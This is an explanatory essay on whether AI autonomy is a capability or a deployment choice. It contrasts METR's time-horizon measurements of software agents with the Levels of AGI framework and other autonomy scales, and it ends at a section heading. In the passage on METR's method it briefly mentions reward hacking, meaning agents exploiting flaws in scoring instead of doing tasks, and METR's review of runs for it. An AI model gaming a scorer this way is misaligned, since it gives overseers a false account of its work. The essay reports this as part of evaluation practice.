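# Is autonomy a capability or a deployment choice? METR's time-horizon findings and the Levels of AGI view

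## What autonomy means, and the view that people grant it

An AI system's autonomy is the degree to which it acts without human involvement. Two well-known lines of research seem to disagree about whether autonomy is a capability or a deployment choice. METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, appears to have measured it rising. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A group at Google DeepMind argues in its Levels of AGI framework (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a human at most tasks) that people choose how much autonomy a system gets, and that greater ability does not determine that choice.

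### Agents, scaffolds and three senses of the word

Both groups write about agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, manages its input and keeps the loop going. For Kwa and colleagues, an agent consists of "an AI model and a scaffold". According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its current results, METR's staff try each new model on a small set of practice tasks and pick a scaffold that suits it before they measure it.

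The scaffold is also a natural place for permissions, because the software that executes the model's commands can ask a person first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval by default and how users who want fewer interruptions turn the approvals off, which does not change the model.

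We therefore need to separate three meanings of "autonomy". Autonomous competence is the ability to complete a task without human help, once the system has the tools and permission. Granted autonomy is how far the people who build or use a system allow it to act without their involvement. People also use the word for clock time, meaning how long a system runs unattended. Competence and permission are separate in the way that driving skill and a licence are, since a person can have either without the other. Time at the wheel depends largely on the length of the road, and a faster driver needs less of it.

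The distinction between competence and permission is older than language models. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues separated self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control, and pointed out that neither guarantees the other. Their example is NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more on their own than they ever did. Failure would have been so costly that the agency kept a sizeable team of engineers to micromanage them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The reverse error is over-trust, letting a machine operate more freely than its abilities warrant.

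Official definitions have treated autonomy both as a capability and as something people grant. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, wrote that autonomy "is a capability (or set of capabilities)", a definition that *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented to an industry audience. The board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) started from delegation. In the study's wording, as reproduced by Cougaar Software, autonomy results from delegating a decision to an authorised entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. The study also made capability a condition, since an autonomous system must be able to compose and select courses of action independently.

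METR reports its results in hours of human work, which can also be confused with an AI's running time. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, rejects the reading that these hours show how long an AI can work independently. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent that does four hours of a programmer's work might run for only forty minutes. Anthropic does measure running time in Claude Code, from when the model starts work to when it stops, and calls the result "an imperfect proxy for autonomy". It is imperfect partly because a more capable model may finish the same job sooner and so score lower.

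### Capability in the Levels of AGI framework

Levels of AGI first appeared online in November 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and revised the text in September 2025. They drew on nine existing accounts of AGI to set out six principles that any good definition should meet. A definition should concern what a system can do, whatever the mechanism, so it should not require consciousness or human-like thought. It should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones (such as learning new skills), but not physical ones. It should "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". It should use test tasks that resemble things people value in the real world. Finally, it should define stages on the path to AGI, much like the standard levels of driving automation.

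The framework rates capability by performance, which is how a system compares with humans at a given task, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. The performance scale starts at Level 0, "No AI". An Emerging system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled human, a Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th (Morris and colleagues originally called this level "Virtuoso"). A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, counts as Superhuman Narrow AI, while the chatbots of September 2023 counted as Emerging AGI because they were competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at most other tasks. Competent AGI would need to match the median skilled adult on most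 cognitive tasks. How many tasks count as "most" is open, and Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark that would settle it.

Autonomy is on neither axis because of Principle 4, which concerns potential. Under that principle, a system counts as an AGI if a demonstration shows that it can perform the required tasks at the required level, whether or not anyone deploys it. Morris and colleagues give the example of labour. A definition that requires AI to have replaced a certain share of workers depends on deployment, which faces legal, ethical and social obstacles that have little to do with what the system can do. Requiring only that AI be *able* to replace those workers avoids this problem.

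"Levels of AGI" also recognises that a system's performance in use can fall short of its potential. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice. The gap arises because most users find it too hard to write the prompts that bring out the system's best work, not because of limits on what it is permitted to do.

### Six levels of autonomy, and what "unlocking" means

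Morris and colleagues put autonomy on its own scale, which describes how a person and an AI system divide the work. For each level, they name the capability at which people could "possibly" or "likely" deploy and adopt that arrangement successfully, and they give examples of its risks.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability that unlocks it | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | None | Those of the status quo |
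| 1: Tool | The human fully controls the task and automates mundane sub-tasks | Possible: Emerging Narrow AI. Likely: Competent Narrow AI | De-skilling; disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a human invokes it | Possible: Competent Narrow AI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
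| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | Anthropomorphising, such as one-sided attachments; rapid societal change |
| 4: Expert | The AI drives; the human guides, gives feedback or does sub-tasks | Possible: Exceptional Narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Societal-scale ennui; mass labour displacement; decline of human exceptionalism |
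| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Likely: Exceptional AGI, artificial superintelligence | Misalignment; concentration of power |

A search engine is a Level 1 tool, and a model that writes code on request is a Level 2 consultant. The Level 5 example is an autonomous personal assistant, which Morris and colleagues still marked "not yet unlocked" in the 2025 revision, though companies now sell products under roughly that description. Level 5's name, "agent," is awkward because the ordinary technical term doesn't imply full autonomy. A coding agent that needs a person's approval for every command is still an agent, though it is far below Level 5.

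A narrow system generally needs a higher performance rating than a general one to unlock the same level of autonomy, because general systems perform unevenly across tasks. An Emerging AGI may perform at Level 2 or even Level 3 on some tasks, and on those it can support more autonomy than its overall rating suggests.

Morris and colleagues' central claim is that growing capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". A system will probably not work well at a given level of autonomy until it is capable enough, but it can then still operate at any lower level. In their example, even when fully self-driving vehicles are widely available, people will have reasons to use a car with no automation: to teach a learner, to examine a candidate for a licence, to enjoy the drive, or to cope with weather in which the sensors fail. Likewise, they write, developers might build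 an AGI but choose not to deploy it autonomously, or give it different levels of autonomy in different settings.

People can still grant a system more autonomy than its capability has unlocked. Morris and colleagues define unlocking by *successful* deployment, so a firm can give a weak system full control without that level of autonomy being unlocked. The result would be over-trust in the sense of Bradshaw and colleagues.

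Bradshaw and colleagues would have objected to the framework's numbered scale, because they listed the belief in "levels of autonomy" as a myth. They gave two reasons. Real work consists of many functions running at once, each with its own split between human and machine, and one machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness. The framework avoids the second objection by putting capability on separate axes. The first applies more strongly, although using different levels for different tasks partly answers it.

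### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI, the company's goal, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues approve of the focus on performance and of economic value as a possible measure. They object that some tasks we associate with intelligence have no clear price, and that a system realises economic value only when someone deploys it. A system that is technically able to do the work might never be deployed, for legal, ethical or social reasons.

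*Levels of AGI* does not object to the words "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter, and how much the two disagree depends on what the phrase means. If it means that people let the system run without supervision, then an AGI locked in a laboratory would no longer count as AGI, which Principle 4 rules out. If it means that the system can do the work without help, then it describes a kind of competence and the conflict mostly disappears. The charter does not specify which meaning it intends. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement of OpenAI's aims, keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not repeat the charter's definition of AGI.

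### Asking for help, and the condition on Level 5

Levels of AGI does not cleanly separate capability from permission. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask a human for help as a metacognitive capability, and treat such capabilities as prerequisites for generality. They want a future AGI benchmark to test it, along with the related skill of calibration, meaning how well a model can predict and judge its own performance. Suppose two agents have the same permissions, and one stops to check an ambiguous instruction with a person while the other guesses. The first involves people more, and on this account it may do so because it is more capable. The amount of human involvement in a deployment therefore depends both on what people allow and on what the system can recognise about its own limits.

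Level 5 is a harder case because its definition, according to Morris and colleagues, implies that the system can act "in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight" and knows when to consult humans. Alignment, which here means roughly acting as people intend, is a property of the system that people can't create by granting permission. Yet the risk they attach to Level 5 is misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that assumes alignment. The most sensible reading is that Level 5 describes an arrangement people should enter only with an aligned system, and that the risk is wrongly believing a system is aligned. On that reading, people still choose whether to grant permission, but whether they choose well depends on properties of the system that performance percentiles don't measure.

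### Autonomy as a design decision

Anthropic sums up *Levels of AGI* as "treating autonomy as a separable deployment choice". This is fair but slightly stronger than the original, since Morris and colleagues also say that their autonomy levels correlate with capability. By contrast, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability and environment. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A highly capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre agent can have high autonomy on simple, well-defined jobs.

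To show this, they vary only the user's role. Their example agent keeps the same model, tools (such as web browsing and code execution), computer and request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At Level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the research and gets search suggestions and summaries from the agent. At Level 2, the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's draft plan, shares the work with it and can take over at any time. At Level 3, the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and direction but who cannot directly take control. At Level 4, the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off on a consequential step. At Level 5, the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

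The two scales should not be merged, although they share some vocabulary. Both use the term "consultant", but it refers to the AI in Levels of AGI and to the user in Feng and colleagues' scale. A Level 5 system in Levels of AGI can recognize when to consult people, but Feng and colleagues' Level 5 gives the agent no way to consult them, so an agent that stopped to consult its user would rank at Level 4 or below.

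Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they understand as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it does sums in the background all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

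Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the two dimensions but deny that designers in regulated fields can set them independently. When an agent acts with less supervision, people have fewer chances to catch its errors, so it can be reliable only if it is allowed to do less. The paper grades agency in five steps, from reasoning over supplied text to making changes in official records that are hard to undo. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings can run almost unsupervised because it cannot alter any official record, but one that files contracts needs closer supervision, at least for now. This is a good argument about which combinations are wise, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that the combinations are possible and that someone chooses among them.

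Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, and would have to renew the certificate when the tools or the environment changed. They caution that a lower level does not necessarily make an agent safer. An agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that can do so after a user clicks "approve".

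One proposed way to find an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on the tasks without help. If it reaches the mark on all the main tasks, it is Level 5. Otherwise, a standby user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then by giving advice, and gets more involved each round until the agent passes. The least involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level.

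This procedure does not fit well with their definition. An agent may fail the unaided round because its developer built it to wait for approval, or because it cannot do the task without guidance. The developer could fix the first problem by changing the design, while the second might require a better model. In both cases the agent is rated below Level 5, and readers cannot tell the reason from the score alone. For an agent with no built-in stops, the test measures how little help it needs, which is autonomous competence. The opening round, in which the agent works alone and must reach a pass mark, closely resembles METR's own tests.

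## What METR's time horizon measures

METR's tests also leave an agent to work alone, but METR reports the result as a length of time. Kwa and colleagues wanted a single scale for comparing models as far apart as OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. Ordinary benchmarks do this poorly because models reach the top score on each new benchmark sooner than on the last, and old models can do almost nothing on a test hard enough for a new one. So Kwa and colleagues rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and then worked out each agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

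### Timing people and scoring agents

The original suite has 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a varied set of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are machine learning research engineering problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps of one to 30 seconds that Kwa and colleagues added to measure models from before 2023. The shortest tasks are trivial, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. In a 56-minute task, the programmer has to infer from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to speed up, by a factor of 30, a tool for testing trades on past data.

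METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them doing the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. Failed attempts do not count towards the rating, and on HCAST and RE-Bench people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates instead.

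Each agent then tries each task about eight times (METR now does six runs). It works without help until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text processed. Since every agent works alone, a newer model's longer horizon can't come from being given more freedom. A program scores the result, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail. For tasks with continuous scores, the pass mark represents human performance, which for RE-Bench means the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. METR staff also review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

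### The formula, with an example

Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each agent's passes and fails:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task, t is the time the task takes people, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β, which also differs between agents, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the predicted probability is σ(0), which is one half. Given the task times and the agent's results, the regression finds the values of h and β that fit them best.

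With natural logarithms, the formula means that the odds of success are (h/t) to the power β. The following example is an illustration, not METR's own calculation. Estimates that METR (2026) published in January give Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 60 minutes (59 in one rerun). Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in five, is generally four to six times shorter. If it is four times shorter for this model, it is 15 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and 60 divided by 15 is also 4, so β is 1. For a four-hour task, h/t is one quarter, so the odds of success are 1 to 4, a 20% chance. If the 80% horizon were six times shorter, β would be about 0.77 and the chance about 25%.

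The curve is therefore shallow. On the same assumptions, the model would finish one in nine eight-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on each task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which at the time had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. Every run had the same outcome in 83% of system-task pairs, compared with the roughly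 60% that METR's curve would imply if runs were independent. Much of a task's difficulty for an AI thus depends on features of the task other than its length. Because the horizon is an average over many tasks, it is a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular job.

### What an hour stands for

METR uses the hours in a time horizon to express how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. Long work isn't always difficult in this sense. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

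A model's time horizon depends on whose completion times METR uses. The people it hired knew their fields but had never seen the projects, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, so a fix that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could count as anything from a 100-minute task to a six-hour one. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents much less work than an experienced employee does in a day.

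Most jobs are also less tidy than the tasks in the suite, which are self-contained, come with clear instructions, have answers that a program can check and involve no dealings with other people. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, particularly where there was no clear feedback or where they had to seek out information they hadn't been given. But performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth, though a program could score even the tasks in the messier half. In later work, METR found that agents' performance was substantially lower when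 it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

Time horizons also differ between fields. METR found similar exponential growth outside software but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The measure hardly works in some fields. According to Nguyen and Fithian, when METR tried it on questions about videos, the time people needed was only weakly related to whether an AI succeeded. A horizon means little without that relation. A model therefore has no single time horizon, and METR's headline figure is for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

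### From seven months to under four

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. This is the well-known seven-month figure, equivalent to growth of about 3.3 times a year. The 80% horizon, which requires greater reliability, doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days, but remained much shorter. o3 was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain, an early hint that growth had sped up.

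METR's January 2026 release, Time Horizon 1.1, strengthened the hint of faster growth. It enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, the same as in METR's older estimates once they included 2025 models. For models since 2023, however, it fell from 165 days to 131. Part of this change came from the new task selection. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better but accepts that it measures a slightly different trend.

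The long tasks remained the weak point, because people had been timed on only five of the 31. This became a serious problem within weeks. In February METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval is so wide because the model failed too few tasks. METR needs many failures to find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, but the model solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least once. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

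METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers abilities that could speed up AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

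| Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original suite | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1, with original estimates for the oldest models | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to late 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 to late 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Recent models, November 2026 | Enlarged suite | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

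These rates are easy to mix up. Newsroom America, for instance, describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, which is close to the rate since 2023. The figures of 17 times a year and 10 times a year rest on different tasks and models, so the drop between them doesn't show that progress has slowed. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon is instead 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

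The November results were weaker on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in code and mathematics. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The 3.6-month figure is good evidence that models are improving quickly at software work that can be checked, but we shouldn't assume that their ability to choose a research direction is growing at the same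 rate.

### Do the numbers hold up statistically?

METR's formula uses the logarithm of human time, so METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty. The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a three-minute one. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

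Their model also predicted results on tasks not used to fit it more accurately than METR's approach did, on all twelve measures they tried. The estimates changed most for AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. But the overall trend still holds. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each system from its passes and fails, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore accurately show growing ability on these tasks even where the minutes on its axis are wrong.

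The human times are a second source of error, because METR treats each task's time rating as exact. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals on individual horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a one-hour horizon might really be 26 minutes or 2 hours 18 minutes.

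Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, so is every horizon, and the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. Kwa and colleagues had similarly written that they trusted the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. One could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The human times for the longest tasks would then be too short, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

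Neither METR's curve nor either reanalysis explains why agents fail more often on longer tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with a model in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two ranked AI systems in much the same order and produced horizons of similar size. The paper concludes that a horizon summarizes results on one benchmark and is not a constant that belongs to an AI system.

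Rating tasks by one person's working time may stop making sense as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the roughly straight relation between time and difficulty is not guaranteed to continue past 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in their data. Cotra gives a reason to think it might not. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, but a month-long project divides fairly well into parts, and projects that take years of labour nearly always do. If most long projects are bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make steady progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that no one needs to understand the whole could itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring such work by the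 calendar time a large team would need.

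## Should the ability to work unaided count as capability?

METR's results support a short argument that the ability to finish work unaided is a capability:

1. A capability is what a system can do if people let it.
2. METR gives every agent broadly the same tools and the same permission.
3. Some models still succeed far more often than others, and newer models succeed at longer tasks.
4. The differences therefore come from the systems and not from the permission.

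The definition in the first step is common. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Morris and colleagues should accept something similar, because their Principle 4 concerns potential rather than deployment. An agent that fails half the time does not succeed reliably, but the argument works equally well with the 80% horizon, which has grown at almost the same rate.

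The second step is also roughly right. Kwa and colleagues gave the agents the same means of acting as the people they timed, and no agent had to wait for anyone's approval.

### What improved from one model to the next

To see how newer models differed, Kwa and colleagues hand-labelled a sample of failed runs from two agents, one built on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and the other on OpenAI's later model o1.

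| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 failed runs) | o1 (32 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task prematurely | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

When an agent keeps repeating a failed action, a human could often rescue it with a remark, so the drop from 12 to 2 is fairly direct evidence of greater independence. In one debugging run, GPT-4 Turbo put a stray backslash into a Python file and failed to fix the error despite many attempts. A newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also made several bad edits on that task, but then changed its approach and rewrote the whole file.

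However, premature abandonment, where the agent submits a nonsensical or unchecked answer partway through the work, rose from a quarter of the failures to half. These are shares of failed runs only, and o1 failed on harder tasks, so o1 may not have given up more often overall. Still, o1 had not become better at every part of working alone.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 may be partly due to developers using reinforcement learning to make models more "agentic", meaning able to take many actions in sequence towards completing a task. Such training changes the model itself, so if this explanation is right, the growth since 2024 is growth in capability, whatever permissions users later set. Kwa and colleagues did not test the explanation. They allow that the gain could be a one-time boost from easy improvements, but think it more likely that agency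 training will speed up the trend.

### The score belongs to a model and its scaffold

The agents all had the same permission, but they did not all run in the same scaffold. Most models ran in a basic scaffold, where the model proposes one command at each step. o1 did poorly in it, and Kwa and colleagues report that it seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and "generally acting as an agent". They moved it to a scaffold called Triframe, which has the model draft a plan, propose three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and score all six twice. Triframe then runs the command with the highest average score. Some of the competence in o1's result may therefore have come from Triframe, which made the model consider alternatives before it acted.

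METR also put uneven effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance. It spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much less on the other models. Kwa and colleagues write that good elicitation can make a very large difference, and they treat their results as a reasonable lower bound.

An agent's budget also matters. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein, who co-wrote the paper, put the limit for recent models at about 8 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes). METR now checks whether each model had enough tokens. Even so, more than 80% of the successful runs in the original study cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. An evaluator could spend far more on each task and might measure a longer horizon for the same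 model.

Sources disagree about how much scaffolds matter. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent gain in real-world capability came from two commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's chart misses this gain because METR uses its own scaffolds. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the scaffolds directly and found that neither product seemed to outperform METR's defaults, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The post's claim therefore looks weak for unaided work, though the commercial scaffolds may still help in ways that only show up when a user is present.

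Autonomous competence is still a capability rather than a matter of permission, because a scaffold that plans better changes what the system can do. An approval prompt only affects which actions are allowed. But the argument's conclusion should be narrowed to say that the ability to work unaided is a capability of a model with a particular scaffold and budget. It isn't "raw" capability, if that means a property of the model by itself.

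### Does a longer horizon mean more independence?

The early part of METR's time-horizon trend is weak evidence about autonomy. A model's horizon could rise because it works better alone or because it knows more, and for the earliest models, knowledge is the better explanation. Kwa and colleagues write that tasks of less than a minute "do not require agency", and these were the only tasks that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do. The tasks were multiple-choice questions and single blanks to fill in, which the models answered from a simple prompt rather than in an agent loop. Rein told AXRP that GPT-2 "totally flops" in the loop that METR uses for recent models.

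Kwa and colleagues partly answer this. In an earlier version of the paper, they fitted the trend using only tasks that take about a minute or more and models from 2023 to 2025. The horizon doubled every 191 days, compared with 212 days for the full data (later revised to 207). So the growth does not depend on the short tasks. But similar rates don't show that the same ability was growing throughout, and the 191-day estimate rests on about ten models, only two of them from 2023.

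Even on the longer tasks, human time may measure difficulty in general. The forum critique *The “Length” of “Horizons”* uses scare quotes because of this worry, describing METR as ranking tasks by human time and then ranking models by the "difficulty" of the tasks they complete. Rein answers that METR is trying to leave expertise out. Models can solve olympiad mathematics problems that defeat almost everyone, but they have struggled with errands such as booking a flight. A benchmark of increasingly hard expert questions would miss this weakness.

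Timing only people who already have the relevant skills removes some of the effect of expertise. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, points out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a few minutes if you know how, so METR's method would rate them about equally, even though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein thinks that what remains may be closer to agency, with the number of actions a task requires as a rough intuition, but calls this "very much an open area". Expertise still matters for some tasks. Rein says that one of METR's hard tasks, finding two inputs that give the same output under a modified version of MD5 (an old hashing algorithm), depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

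Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, object that completion time mixes the difficulty of a task with the ability of the people doing it. They count steps instead. Their method groups an agent's low-level actions, such as mouse clicks, into meaningful steps, and a task's complexity is the number of steps it contains. They then define an agent's autonomy as:

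Autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}

Here SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity k, and H is the success rate that the user requires. An agent's autonomy is the most complex class of task that it completes often enough without help. This is similar to METR's time horizon, but it measures tasks in steps instead of hours, and Wang and colleagues call the result a "capability boundary". They found that success falls sharply as complexity rises, even in software engineering, where agents do best. However, a count of steps ignores how much the steps depend on one another and how much the surroundings change. Wang and colleagues could not estimate these two features reliably from task descriptions, yet they may be what makes a task hard to do without help.

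Independence might not be a separate ability. *PACE* (2026) points out that SWE-Bench, a test in which agents fix faults in real software, draws on planning, code generation and verification, all of which cheaper tests already measure without an agent loop. In principle, results on those cheaper tests should then predict success on agent tasks. If that is right, autonomous competence is mostly a combination of ordinary abilities, used without help. It would still be a capability, but a rising time horizon would reflect general improvement more than growth in a distinct ability to work alone.

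METR's tasks also contain little of what makes independence hard in ordinary jobs. On the 16-point messiness scale, the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. One of Rein's colleagues would not call any of the tasks messy, partly because each one specifies what the agent should do. In real work, figuring out what to do is often much of the challenge.

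### The argument that autonomy is a choice

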